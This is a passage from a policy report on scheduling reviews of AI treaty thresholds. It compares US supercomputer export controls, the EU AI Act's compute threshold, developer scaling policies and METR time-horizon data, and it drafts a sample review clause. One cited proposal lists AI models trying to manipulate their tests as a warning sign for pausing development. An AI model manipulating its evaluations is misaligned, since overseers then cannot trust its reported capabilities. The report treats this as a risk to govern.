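The review interval came from the lag, not from a growth rate. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), Podesta explained that his officials reviewed the levels about every six months because the statute worked on a six-month cycle. This was still a reasonable interval for the growth they were watching. With six months between reviews and a six-month lag, a level has to last through twelve months of growth, in which chips with a 16-month doubling time become only 1.7 times as fast. Chip speed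 alone can't explain why the level rose 13-fold between July 1999 and January 2001.

### What the forecasts missed

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to choose the speed threshold for controlling computers, as well as a date for reviewing it. Their lower bound was the speed of computers so small and widely sold that no government could control them. Their upper bound was the minimum speed needed for important military uses. Officials could choose any threshold between the two, but if the lower bound rose above the upper one, no threshold would work.

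The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and forecast that it would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military uses began at around 7,000 MTOPS and another at 10,000. On this forecast, officials would lose the ability to restrict the first group within about two years, however often they met. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same idea in their enforcement breaking point for hidden AI data centres.

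GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) disputed the lower bound, objecting that the study had no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. It also found that the countries of concern could not readily buy them from foreign suppliers without restrictions. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

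The 1995 study's forecast of what officials would give up trying to control held up well for more than four years. In February 2000 the White House judged 12,500 MTOPS to be a realistic and enforceable level, not far below the 16,000 the study had predicted. Eleven months later, the level had risen to 85,000 MTOPS.

Most of the difference came from linking more chips together. The July 1999 level of 6,500 MTOPS roughly matched a computer with four of the Pentium chips expected in mid-2000. The January 2001 level matched 32 Pentium IIIs, because the Defense Department had decided that relatively unskilled people could network computers up to that speed. Eight times as many chips, each about 1.6 times as fast, account for the 13-fold rise. Goodman and colleagues had given networking minimal attention, though they recommended a separate study of it.

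According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an advisory committee told the Commerce Department in May 1999 that people had already built clusters of ordinary computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. That was ten times the higher of the two export control levels then in force. Two months later the White House announced new levels of 6,500 and 12,300. A shorter review interval would not have helped, because officials had recent data and still set limits for single machines.

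It is less certain how much clusters undermined the controls. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software people had to do much of the work by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis also concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine. The controls probably still slowed foreign weapons programmes somewhat and added to their work, even after the controls stopped limiting the total computing power those programmes could assemble.

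The next forecast instead overestimated how soon faster computers would be available. In January 2002 the Bush administration raised the level to 190,000 MTOPS because it expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips to be widely available early that year. GAO checked with the ten companies the administration had named and found that only one was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to.

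Officials had set the threshold for dangerous technology using a sales forecast from the computer industry, which wanted to sell that technology and had asked for the higher level. The Commerce Department could have tested the forecast with a formal study of foreign supply, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources. The State Department replied that the decision was still sound because clusters had made the controls ineffective. Even if that was true, it did not justify relying on the industry's forecast.

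An AI treaty body would face a similar temptation, because developers know the most about their next models and will usually have a view on where the threshold should be.

### Changing the number and changing the unit

Officials could raise the MTOPS limit within months, but replacing MTOPS itself took more than six years. They recognised in mid-1999 that the measure was failing, and in *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) the White House announced that a review had found no effective way to control hardware. The administration wanted to remove most of the controls and concentrate on specialised military software. But it read the 1997 law as requiring controls based on MTOPS, so it raised the limit again and asked Congress to repeal the requirement.

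In May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207. Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004 that agreed on a new formula, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, approved it in December 2005. Two months later the President adopted it for the United States, with a threshold of 0.75 "weighted teraflops". Between mid-1999 and February 2006, chip speed would have doubled almost five times at the 16-month pace, or about four times at 20 months.

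The new unit was better at distinguishing specialised supercomputers from ordinary commercial machines. However, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials had chosen a threshold of 0.75 over the other values they considered, because they had not documented the steps. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

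In July 1999 the White House said it wanted to stop relying on ad hoc judgements and tie the controls to what was widely available on the market, an approach closer to indexing. This required a definition of "widely available", but neither law nor regulation had one even in 2006.

### The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) contrasts this fixed threshold with the training compute of frontier systems, which has doubled about every six months and grown 350 million-fold in 13 years.

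On paper, the EU can update its threshold much more easily than the United States could. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the number through a *delegated act*, which does not require a new law. Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite this power as a model for revising thresholds quickly.

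The EU AI Act contains no formula for adjusting its compute threshold and sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether the threshold is still appropriate. The first general report on the Act is due by August 2029, with another every four years. If compute doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold in four years, and it would grow about 2,600-fold between December 2023, when lawmakers agreed on the Act, and August 2029.

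The threshold was still 10²⁵ when Ansari wrote in April 2026. By then, training compute had doubled almost five times since the agreement, a 25-fold increase. Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, so the delay may not be neglect. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry that better algorithms will let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

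Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which weakens the case for raising the threshold to that number. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from these models, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one. Raising the threshold in step with the largest training runs assumes that the most capable models are also the largest, which was no longer reliably true in 2026.

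Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a better basis for an update. Officials would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. If a score that once took 10²⁵ FLOP took only 2.5 × 10²⁴, officials might cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level. The proposal doesn't specify which tests to use, and it would need a large safety margin while the tests remain imprecise.

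### Developers' own triggers

AI companies tried to link testing more directly to growth. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. Google DeepMind aimed in its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

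If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, it takes 6.7 months to grow fourfold and 8.7 months to grow sixfold, so the three-month deadline would usually come first. The compute multiple mattered mainly when a company trained a much larger model, since a single run could exceed it within weeks.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended its deadline from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The square-root rule leaves out this drawback of frequent reviews because it assumes that every session works equally well. If testers need four months to find out what a model can do, a three-month deadline means worse information as well as more work.

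Both companies have since relied less on fixed multiples, Anthropic moving to regular risk reports and Google DeepMind to its unquantified safety buffer.

The change probably happened because effective compute became hard to interpret. A company can estimate it from a model's loss, by calculating how much compute older methods would have needed to predict text equally well. That worked acceptably while most progress came from pretraining. But a trigger based on loss would have shown hardly any growth between GPT-4o and o1, the two models Kaplan compared.

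Fixed review dates avoid this problem, and Anthropic published risk reports on schedule in February and August 2026. The dispute then moved to whether the company had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The reports gave outsiders something to check but did not settle that question.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment that about 30 governments support. It sets no rules, so its schedule shows how quickly information alone goes out of date.

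The experts finished writing the first full edition in early December 2024 and published it in late January 2025. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, judged them important enough to add a note at the front. In October 2025 his team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between the yearly editions because, it said, AI moves too quickly for one publication a year to keep pace. A second update followed in November and the next full edition in February 2026.

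At the 2025 doubling time of about four months, the length of tasks that AI could complete grew more than fourfold between the first edition and the first update. The team could respond without anyone's consent, and each update took modest effort because it covered only part of the subject. The October update dealt mainly with capabilities and the November one with safeguards. A treaty's technical body could update its data in the same way, though states would still have to agree on what to change.

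### Comparing the failures

Counting doublings puts the four cases on a common scale, although each doubling is of a different quantity:

| Case | Gap | Doubling time | Doublings in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export level, January 1996 to July 1999 | 41 months | 16 months (chip speed) | 2.6 |
| EU threshold, December 2023 to April 2026 | 28 months | 6 months (training compute) | 4.7 |
| Anthropic's testing deadline after October 2024 | 6 months | 3.3 months (effective compute, assumed) | 1.8 |
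| Safety Report, January to October 2025 | 8.5 months | 4 months (task length) | 2.1 |

The EU had already let more doublings pass by April 2026 than the United States did between 1996 and 1999. The American failure in those years and the Safety Report's need for updates both resulted from intervals that were too long. The EU's problem is instead that the Commission can act in any month but has no deadline for deciding. This supports the premise that parties cannot count on timely revision unless they must meet by a set date.

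Lag was most damaging in the United States between 1999 and 2001, when the law trailed behind officials even though they met often. It also affected the Safety Report, by a matter of weeks.

The most serious failure was that the measures stopped being meaningful, and more frequent reviews did not fix this. MTOPS no longer reflected the computing power a buyer could assemble, nor effective compute what a model could do. The EU's threshold is exposed to the same problem. In the American case, reviews every six months led officials to admit within 18 months that the measure had failed, but they lacked the authority to replace it.

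Four cases are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs, and they are even weaker evidence about a treaty among rivals, because in each case one institution could make routine changes without a competitor's consent. Clinton had to wait for Congress but did not need China's agreement, and Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes.

Even friendly states found it difficult to cooperate on export controls. The United States and Japan made an agreement on supercomputer exports in 1984 and modified it in 1986, 1990 and 1994. When the United States raised its threshold to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and went only to 1,500. The Wassenaar Arrangement sets control levels by consensus among its members, which numbered 33 in 2002. That year the American level was 190,000 MTOPS, while the other members remained at 28,000. State Department officials feared that acting alone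 would make later agreements harder to reach.

Every American revision in the table up to 2002 raised the level. An outdated level hurt an industry that earned more than half of its revenue abroad, so the companies had good reason to demand a review, and the 2002 increase began with a letter from their lobby group. By contrast, an outdated cap on AI training would usually be too loose, because developers learn to do more with the same compute, so the companies and states with the most influence would gain from delay. None of the four cases shows a government persuading a rival to accept a stricter number on schedule.

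## Writing the review clause and checking that it works

American officials could raise their export limit every six months, but they could not change the unit it was measured in. An AI treaty's review clause should specify who has powers of this kind, because once the treaty is signed, any party that benefits from a bad rule can block changes to it.

### A fixed number of months or a formula

A fixed interval is simple because nobody has to certify a growth rate, and foreign ministries can plan budgets and delegations years ahead. But if the interval turns out to be wrong, it can be hard to change. Article XIV of the specimen treaty sets conferences three years apart, and a single objecting party could block an amendment to shorten that. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

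With a formula, the interval shortens automatically when growth speeds up, and a state that prefers the old interval has to persuade the others to keep it. The parties will argue about the growth rate instead of the interval, so the rest of the clause has to limit the damage that a wrong or dishonest rate can do. A sensible compromise is for the parties to use the latest rate at each session to set the date of the next one, within a minimum and maximum interval, so that diplomats always have a date in the calendar.

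### The measure and its successor

The clause should name a published measure that suits the treaty's main obligation. For safeguards on systems that can work unaided, that measure is the time horizon. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so any party can recalculate the doubling time. The formula needs only the doubling time, which ErnestScribbler found much less sensitive to errors in the human timings than the horizons themselves. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a good reason to track real work too, but the companies control those figures, so they are better as a cross-check than as the basis for the review date.

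Any test the parties choose will eventually become too easy to measure the most capable models. In March 2025 the frontier horizon was about an hour. Drafters who trusted the seven-month doubling time would have expected it to reach 16 hours in mid-2027, but by May 2026 METR was already warning that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues had noted that individual benchmarks were saturating faster and faster.

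The clause therefore needs a rule for replacing the test. One option is to limit the error range for the best model, for example by requiring the top to be no more than five times the bottom. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 would have met this limit with a ratio of about 4, and Claude Opus 4.5 would have failed it in December 2025 with a ratio of about 12. The enlarged task set that METR (2026) released at the end of January reduced the ratio for Opus 4.5 to 4.3. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose range Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of more than 12. Since long tasks take months to prepare, the treaty body should be required to start building a new test when the limit is crossed. It can keep using the old test in the meantime, because the doubling time remains usable for a while after individual scores become imprecise.

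During the changeover, the treaty body should calculate each growth rate from one test only, because even changing the software that runs the tasks can change the rate. METR gave the same tasks to the same models under its old and new software. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time works out to 3.7 months with the old software and 3.4 with the new, which changes the review interval by about five weeks. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as tests grow to include longer tasks. These plots would help the parties see whether a new rate reflects the models or the test.

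The publisher may also stop releasing measurements or skip an important model. An annex should list substitute measures in order of preference. If none of them yields a figure, the parties should meet after the shortest interval the clause allows. This gives states that dislike frequent sessions a reason to keep the measurement going.

### Certifying the rate

A certifier needs access to unreleased models and independence from the people who built them. Outside researchers are independent, but they get access only on the developer's terms. When METR assessed Anthropic, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms are decent for a voluntary arrangement, but a rival government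 could not check the result.

Scher and colleagues propose stronger powers for the treaty's technical body, which could test any model from a declared training run, at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. It would pass all the information it received to the United States and China so that each could check compliance independently, but neither would get access to the other's models.

Parties could gain from a growth estimate that is too low or too high. A state whose developers are doing well under a loose cap wants a low estimate, because it postpones the review session. A state that is behind may want a high estimate, to bring the session forward and, if the cap falls by a formula, to tighten it on everyone sooner.

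This takes little cheating, as the four record-setting models of 2025 show. The line through them has a doubling time of 4.0 months, which gives an interval of about seven months with a tolerance of 10 and a six-month lag. If the developer of the last model had trained it to score 220 minutes instead of 320, just above the previous record of 214, the doubling time would have risen to 5.1 months and the interval to almost eleven. A score of 160 minutes would have shortened the interval instead. The model would not have set a record, so the calculation would have excluded it, and the line through the other three has a doubling time of 3.1 months.

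Certifiers can reduce the effect of this kind of cheating by calculating the growth rate between every pair of models and taking the median. With the same four models, the false score then adds about two months to the interval, instead of the nearly four it adds when they fit a line. Using more models would reduce the effect further.

The parties could also have three teams calculate the rate from the same test results and use the middle figure. One dishonest team could then not move the result outside the range of the other two. If the United States and China each named a team, however, both might prefer a low rate, since their developers have the most to gain from an outdated cap. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a bloc with one collective vote on rule changes, and such a bloc could name the third team. None of this helps if a developer has rigged the test results,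 so inspectors have to run the tests.

### A shortest and a longest interval

The lag sets the minimum interval, here six months, because parties who meet more often start revising rules that are not yet in force. A maximum protects them in case the growth rate they used to set the date was too low. Twelve months is a reasonable maximum, as the back-test below shows.

With a tolerance of 10 and a six-month lag, these limits mean that the formula determines the date only if the doubling time is between 3.6 and 5.4 months. Below that range the parties meet every six months, and above it every twelve. This is arguably just a choice between one session a year and two, but treaties usually leave even that choice to whoever can block an amendment.

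When growth is very fast, the minimum also allows more growth than the parties agreed to tolerate. At a doubling time of 2 months, the measured quantity would grow 64-fold before new rules replaced the old ones, instead of the agreed tenfold. The clause should require the parties to correct for the excess at the session. For a cap on training compute that becomes less strict at that rate, they would divide the cap by 6.4.

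### What the technical body may change

A treaty's thresholds go out of date faster than its purposes, so the technical body should be able to change them between sessions. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a thirty-day emergency power like the specimen's. Its power also covers the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. After thirty days, a change needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either government could restore an outdated threshold by withholding consent, without giving a reason.

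A better rule would keep a stricter threshold in force until the next session, then let it lapse unless the parties confirm it. Only the session could loosen a threshold. Scher and colleagues worry about overzealous officials who impose misguided restrictions, and this rule would give such officials more power. But with sessions at most a year apart, a mistake would last months, while under a three-year schedule it could last years. Banned research is a harder case because the draft would have states punish researchers who do it. An official should not be able to create a new offence overnight, so the governments should make that decision.

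Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet" that would allow rules only to become more permissive. It would protect chip owners from abusive later rules, but they note that it would also prevent new restrictions after evidence had confirmed a danger. This ratchet is unsuitable for a cap that weakens as training becomes more efficient, because such a cap has to be tightened to keep its effect.

The technical body should have no power over the tolerance factor, the formula or the list of measures. If it did, it could choose when governments next review its work.

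### Late, failed and early sessions

If the old rules continue after a failed session, a state that benefits from them has a strong incentive to make it fail. Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter fallback, in which their rule-enforcing chips would revert to a basic set of rules when the current ones expire. The basic set could still allow most uses other than AI research and development. They think this would be technically very hard in early versions of the hardware, and that major states would not accept an indefinite loss of frontier research.

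Treaty drafters could write a similar fallback that doesn't need special chips. Large new training runs would halt until the parties agree, while existing models keep running. But a state with a secret project would gain from deadlock, because the halt would bind only its rivals. Aarne and Petrie raise the same worry about a state that has found a way around its own chips' controls and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. A harsh fallback therefore suits only a treaty with strong inspections. Without them, letting a cap keep falling on its published schedule is safer.

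The parties should also meet again soon after a failed session. If they normally meet every six months and the doubling time is 3.6 months, a successful session three months after the failed one allows 18-fold growth before new rules take effect. Waiting for the next regular session would allow 32-fold growth.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing more AI research by itself, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. When the signs appeared, specified development work would slow or stop, which is a more drastic response than an early meeting. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

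An automatic pause agreed in advance needs no new rules, so it avoids most of the lag. But the parties would dispute the measurement that triggers a pause more than one that only changes a meeting date, because more would depend on it. Chip use is a plausible trigger for an automatic pause because inspectors can count chips. The amount of research AI does by itself is much more open to dispute, as the argument over Anthropic's threshold showed, so it should only bring a review session forward.

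A faster growth rate should bring the session forward too. If the certifiers recalculate every quarter, the clause can let a new figure advance the date but never postpone it, so nobody gains from producing a slow reading just before a session. Random errors will also advance the date, but this is a small drawback. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and independent errors of about 10%, acting on the fastest of three readings would bring the session forward by a little over a month on average.

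### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any draft treaty. It assumes a tolerance of 10 and a lag of six months.

1. Each review session sets the date of the next. The interval in months is D × log₂(10) − 6, rounded to the nearest month, but never less than 6 or more than 12.
2. D is the doubling time, in months, of the first usable measure in Annex 1. Three teams calculate it every quarter from the same test results. The United States names one team, China names one, and the other parties together name one. The middle figure counts. If a team does not report, the lower of the remaining figures counts. If there is no figure, the interval is 6 months.
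3. If a new figure would bring the session forward by a month or more, the session moves to the earlier date, or to 60 days after the teams publish the figure if that is later. No figure postpones a session.
4. If the formula gives less than 6 months, the session tightens the thresholds in Annex 2 to make up for the expected growth beyond tenfold.
5. Between sessions, the technical body may tighten a threshold in Annex 2. The change ends at the close of the next session unless the parties confirm it. Only a session may loosen a threshold.
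6. If a session fails or does not take place, the thresholds in Annex 2 continue to move on their published schedule, and the parties meet again within three months.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a session on 1 January would set the next one for 1 July. At 4.3 months, the next one would be on 1 September.

### Back-testing the formula from March 2025

Suppose the parties had met in March 2025, when METR published its first estimate of the doubling time, and had used the formula without any limits. With a doubling time of 7 months, a tolerance of 10 and a lag of six months, they would have scheduled the next session for August 2026, about 17 months later. By the time new rules took effect, time horizons would have grown about 42-fold if the true doubling time was 4.3 months, and about 88-fold if it was 3.6.

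The real outcome was probably between those two figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Faisal reports about a working week for the best models of November 2026. If that means 40 hours, horizons doubled 5.3 times in 21 months, or once every 3.9 months, although METR changed its tasks during that period. At that rate, horizons would have grown about 60-fold before the rules changed.

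The table compares this with three ways the parties could have met sooner.

| Rule applied in March 2025 | Next session | Growth if D was 4.3 months | Growth if D was 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with D = 7, no limits | August 2026 | 42 times | 88 times |
| Maximum interval of 12 months | March 2026 | 18 times | 32 times |
| Recalculation in August 2025 | December 2025 | 11 times | 17 times |
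| Formula with D = 4 from the start | October 2025 | 8.5 times | 13 times |

The maximum interval more than halves the growth between reviews, even if no one notices that the rate has changed. If the doubling time had stayed at 7 months, the parties would have met five months earlier than necessary, which would have done little harm.

The recalculation uses the 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt published in August 2025. His estimate was one researcher's reading of a few months of releases, and official certifiers might have wanted more evidence. But if they had waited for METR's own revision to 131 days at the end of January 2026, the session would already have been two months overdue at that rate. With 60 days' notice, the parties would have met at the end of March, no sooner than under the 12-month maximum.

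The last row uses a figure that was available from the start. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report included a tentative estimate, based on only six data points, that horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024. Parties who planned on the middle of that range would have kept growth close to their tolerance, but partly by luck, because the easy stretch of the scale that Fithian found may have exaggerated the speed-up.

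The back-test covers a single episode, in which growth sped up. There was no treaty at the time, so nobody had a reason to distort the readings. The back-test supports a maximum interval and quarterly recalculation, but it can't show that a tolerance of 10 was the right choice.

### Signs that the interval is wrong

The most useful check is how much the measure grew between the date of the data behind the old rules and the day new rules replaced them. Suppose the parties chose a 12-month interval with a six-month lag, and the measure grew 30-fold. That is 4.9 doublings in 18 months, so the doubling time must have been about 3.7 months. If the certified doubling time was correct, the lag was probably longer than assumed. For example, with a six-month interval and a doubling time of 3.6 months, 22-fold growth means the old data were 16 months old, so the lag was ten months instead of six. Where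 the maximum or minimum interval determined the date, the parties should compare growth with what they expected for that interval, because growth will differ from their tolerance even if every estimate was right.

Frontier systems may also pass a capability level before the parties hold the review meant to precede it. One early crossing could be a jump in capability, but early crossings in two successive intervals suggest that the growth rate or the tolerance used to set the interval is wrong.

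Sessions that change nothing are harder to interpret. If growth was well below the tolerance, the rules probably still work and the parties are meeting too often. If growth exceeded the tolerance and they still changed nothing, they are deadlocked, and a different date won't help. They should look at the voting rule and at what happens when a session fails.

Some emergency meetings are normal. If jumps arrive at random about once a year and each one triggers a meeting, the chance of three or more meetings in a year is about 8%. Three meetings in a year would therefore be a reason to check both the growth rate and the trigger. The regular interval is probably too long if the parties changed a threshold at most of those meetings, and the trigger is probably too sensitive if they usually changed nothing.
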